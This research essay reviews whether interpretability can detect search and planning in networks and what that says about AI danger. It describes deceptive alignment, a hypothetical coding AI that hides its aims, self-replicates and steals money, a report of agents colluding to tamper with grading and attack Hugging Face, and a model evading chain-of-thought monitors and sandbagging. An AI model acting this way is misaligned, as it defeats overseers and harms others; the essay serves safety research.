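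InterpBench tests whether a method can find the parts of a circuit, not whether it can distinguish search from heuristics. There seems to be no comparable benchmark for search. The closest tests plant a known goal in a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training language models to please a known authority, then checking whether the method identifies that authority. The results of such tests depend on how researchers plant the behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results on models trained to show a chosen behavior vary strongly and unpredictably with the training recipe.

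A benchmark for detecting search could use pairs of networks that solve the same small mazes equally well. Researchers would train one network in each pair to compare routes and the other to apply a fixed set of heuristics, then give both to investigators who don't know which is which. The benchmark would need a fair number of pairs, because a detector that raised no false alarms on 20 heuristic networks could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it raised none on 86 networks, that limit would fall to about 3.4%, though only for networks trained in the same way.

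## What finding search says about danger

Even a detector that never raised a false alarm would only show that a network searches, and harmless systems such as car route planners search too. To conclude that a network is dangerous, we need several further claims, mostly about the target of the search or the system around the network.

A hypothetical case from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate these claims. An AI system writes software, human programmers compare its proposed changes, and training rewards the better ones. The developers want useful code, but the system comes to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, which programmers use to accept a change. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Later, the system learns enough about the world to understand that people are running it and could shut it down. It waits until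 it is confident that nobody will notice, then hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues don't expect this to happen as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

### From search to harm

For a search process inside this coding system to be dangerous, it first has to control what the system does. In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela looked ahead to a good move but played a different one. An investigator can test for control without decoding any activations, by disabling the search and counting how often the system's actions change. But someone has to locate the search first, and in chess that required knowing the best moves.

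The search also has to cover actions that matter in the world. The Sokoban network can only push boxes around a grid, and the regression networks take no actions. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. The coding system has internet access, which its developers know without looking inside it. But it might search only when choosing how to sort a list, and use heuristics for everything it does online. Disabling the search and checking which online actions change would help show whether the system uses search to choose them. The investigator would need to recognize those actions but not decode any internal states.

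The target also has to differ from what the developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, a network that learned the second goal would navigate competently to the wrong place. Networks with these different goals could have the same wiring, timing and search procedure, so a content-free test could give the same result for both. Telling them apart by behavior requires a maze where the doors aren't red, which someone would probably build only after suspecting that color matters.

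A network whose target differs from its training reward can be harmless, as with the Sokoban network, and one that pursues its training reward can be harmful if the developers rewarded the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes it badly.

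The search must also look far enough ahead, which affects whether the problem shows up during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B. It runs five times, and the developers can correct it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, the correction makes A its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it avoids correction and can go to B in the other three.

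An agent that cares only about the present run goes straight to B, and the developers see the problem. An agent that cares about all five runs behaves perfectly until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

- The objective extends across updates to the network's weights.
- The network can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
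- The network expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Researchers can measure how many moves or tokens ahead a network represents. Leela seems to look ahead no further than about the seventh move, far short of a plan that spans training and deployment. But a count of steps can't establish whether an objective extends past the next weight update, because that depends on what the objective is about.

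Finally, the system is dangerous only if nothing else stops it. The coding system succeeds partly because its overseers miss the first intrusion. Whether real overseers would miss it depends on their monitoring and the system's permissions, so no test of the network alone can establish that nothing would stop the system, even one that reads all of the network's content.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 3% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and the real chances probably depend on the kind of system. Developers tend to give the most capable models the most access, and those models may also plan furthest ahead.

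### Why a warning could matter

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect more learned search, and more divergent targets, as AI systems take on more varied work. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend and the network will face N kinds of situation. Training can tune a response to each kind, or it can build a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs. If building that search costs f(x) bits, each situation receives a total of

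(P − f(x)) / N + x

Tuning from training is split among all N kinds of situation, while the network can apply its whole search to the one it faces. For example, suppose P, the total bits of training, is 100, and each bit of search takes 10 bits of training. With 5 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each one 20 bits, and search alone gives it 10. With 50 kinds, tuning gives each one 2 bits, and search still gives it 10.

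Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that every situation requires a completely different policy. Building a search could also be very difficult, as small transformers had trouble learning to search even modest graphs.

A network's target might diverge from the intended one because training selects networks by their outputs and can't directly distinguish objectives that produce the same outputs. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, a network that maximizes button presses will behave just like one that maximizes lamp light. Hubinger and colleagues expect that many more objectives will fit the training data than will also produce the intended behavior on other inputs.

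"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that some wrong objectives are likely to be easier to pursue than the real one. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care directly about things like food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, a network may do better in training with a simple proxy, because it can use its limited computation for planning instead of working out what serves the real objective.

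Search can make a wrong target more harmful. A set of heuristics may fail in an unfamiliar situation, but a network that searches can find a new route to the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a planner's learned model of reward is systematically biased, improving its predictions of the world could make things worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

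This strengthens the case for a test that works on concepts with no human names. If developers used such a test and found that the coding system compares plans and acts on the result, they would know to inspect it more closely before release, and which parts to inspect first. Jenner told Filan that he had hoped for general methods that could detect planning and, to some extent, locate it.

A reliable finding that a network does not search might be even more useful. Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, requires a network to act now for the sake of what happens after training. If investigators could show that a network can't plan that way, they could rule out one of the most serious dangers without knowing the network's goals. Current methods miss search in too many ways to support that conclusion.

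The argument also assumes that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider this reasonable, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Wrong goals without search

Shah and colleagues don't make this assumption. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting keeps the abilities it needs for the intended task, but its behavior fits a different goal. A model counts as having an ability if a small amount of tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to search, or even to represent a goal internally.

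In one of their examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward. With the bad partner, the agent could still get around obstacles, and it used that skill to follow the partner to the wrong spheres.

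In another example, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and a simple heuristic could account for this.

Developers can therefore find an unintended goal without testing for search, and a network could have such a goal even if a perfect test detected no search in it. But Shah and colleagues didn't test whether their agents searched, and the sphere agent may well have planned its path around obstacles. So the examples are good evidence that diagnosing an unintended goal doesn't depend on search, but weaker evidence that the agents didn't search.

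Search might still affect how serious the failure becomes. A model that asks a redundant question wastes a few seconds, while the system in the merge-button story has to devise a new strategy and wait for the right moment. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to involve models that deceive people about what they are doing. Such a model would have to represent that its actions are not what people intended, and interpretability tools might detect this. However, they warn that using these tools to select models could produce one whose deception the tools can't detect.

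Serious harm doesn't always require a long plan. In another of their hypothetical cases, an AI assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user named Alice. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call because she doesn't want to get sick, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It could do this by copying a persuasive style from its training data, without comparing any plans. If many people relied on such an assistant, the harm could be considerable.

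More varied training makes it harder to judge how dangerous a network is by how much it searches. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a simple game to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Agents trained on short games almost always had monsters around, and when they later played longer games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on longer games fixed this. If Hubinger and colleagues are also right, varied training makes a network more likely to search and brings the goal of that search closer to the intended one. A network that searches more could then be safer than one that searches less.

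Harmless networks also search, at least on a broad definition, including the Sokoban network. In their slides about it, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Knowing the rules of Sokoban and what counts as solving a level helped them greatly with the second question. For a network with an unfamiliar goal, they might be able to answer only the first.

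Jenner told Filan that the impact of his chess result on reducing existential risk was "probably not that amazing". He thought the signs of look-ahead were unusually clean because chess is a simple domain, and he suspected that planning in a language model would look quite different. This limits what researchers can infer about other systems from the chess result, but it isn't an argument against trying to detect planning. It makes sense to develop a test on harmless networks, because researchers can check its results against a known task.

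### Where current agents plan

Most experiments so far have tested for search within one network. Current AI agents are language models that write out their reasoning, use software tools and sometimes work with other agents. The optimization that matters could happen in the activations, in the text or in the exchanges between agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence about the last two. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation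 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board.

The agents soon learned to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. One agent became a coordinator and assigned others to explore ways around the supposed check. METR groups these into three approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, tampering with the transcripts, and tampering with the grading. The assigned agents often passed parts of their work on to others. Then one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, where the group hoped to learn how the scorer worked. After another agent reproduced it, hundreds left their other projects to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part.

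The group generated several plans, tried them and concentrated on one that was working. This comes close to search as defined for a single network, but no single agent had to hold all the options or compare them. Much of the process was visible in the agents' messages and written reasoning.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Others set up "trip-wires" to send the group information about the scorer after their runs had ended. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of these milestones, even with a very long run. It also says that the milestones' difficulty is hard to assess, and that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

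A test of one agent's activations could have missed this search entirely. It might have found that the agent was preparing the next few words of a message, while the alternatives were on the board or held by other agents. A content-free method might still work on the whole group. An investigator could map which agents wrote to which, and see how quickly they changed direction after one succeeded, without understanding the messages. METR did read the messages, and estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. That estimate depends on AI classifiers recognizing what counts as an assignment.

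METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. The reviewing agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents in them had falsified, mostly as small tests. Those agents made little apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, so it is good evidence of what they were trying to do. But METR did not examine their activations, so nobody knows how much planning happened before they wrote it.

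Written reasoning may become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes the decline in monitorability as significant "across most output token lengths".

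OpenAI has not seen Astra hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that, overall, Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results therefore show that a model can leave relevant reasoning out of its text when testers push it to, but they don't show that Astra runs long searches in its activations, since choosing a wrong answer on purpose may take very little planning. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

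Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which usually means that a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this, and the report is weak evidence on its own. If the report is correct, Astra can reuse its weights while computing a single token, as the Sokoban network does between moves. This would remove one of the main reasons to expect hidden search to be difficult for language models.

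### What reading content adds

Auditors can look directly for what a model is inclined to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a particular country. The researchers instilled each behavior by training on either sample conversations or invented documents about the model. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which made four versions for each behavior.

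The auditor was an AI agent based on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model without knowing the hidden behavior, then made ten guesses about what it was. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
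| Chat, plus many prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes varied inputs, and the auditor can guide it with a hint. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

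Five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations. One of the better tools was a separate model that describes activations in words. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, provided little benefit on any type of model.

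The low scores partly reflect how the auditor used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the audit. Sometimes the auditor made little use of the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the evidence from noise or turn it into a hypothesis. A better auditor might get more from the same activations. On the other hand, ten guesses per audit is generous. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behavior, so the rates may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

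A test for search would probably have given much the same result for all 56 models, because they share a base model and most differ in what they are inclined to do rather than in how far ahead they plan. A successful audit identifies that inclination, which is needed to judge whether a model's target differs from the intended one.

But this kind of audit depends on human concepts throughout. The auditor had to put its guesses into words, and a classifier compared them with a written description of the behavior. If a model pursued something nobody could describe, the auditor could read its activations and still have no correct guess.
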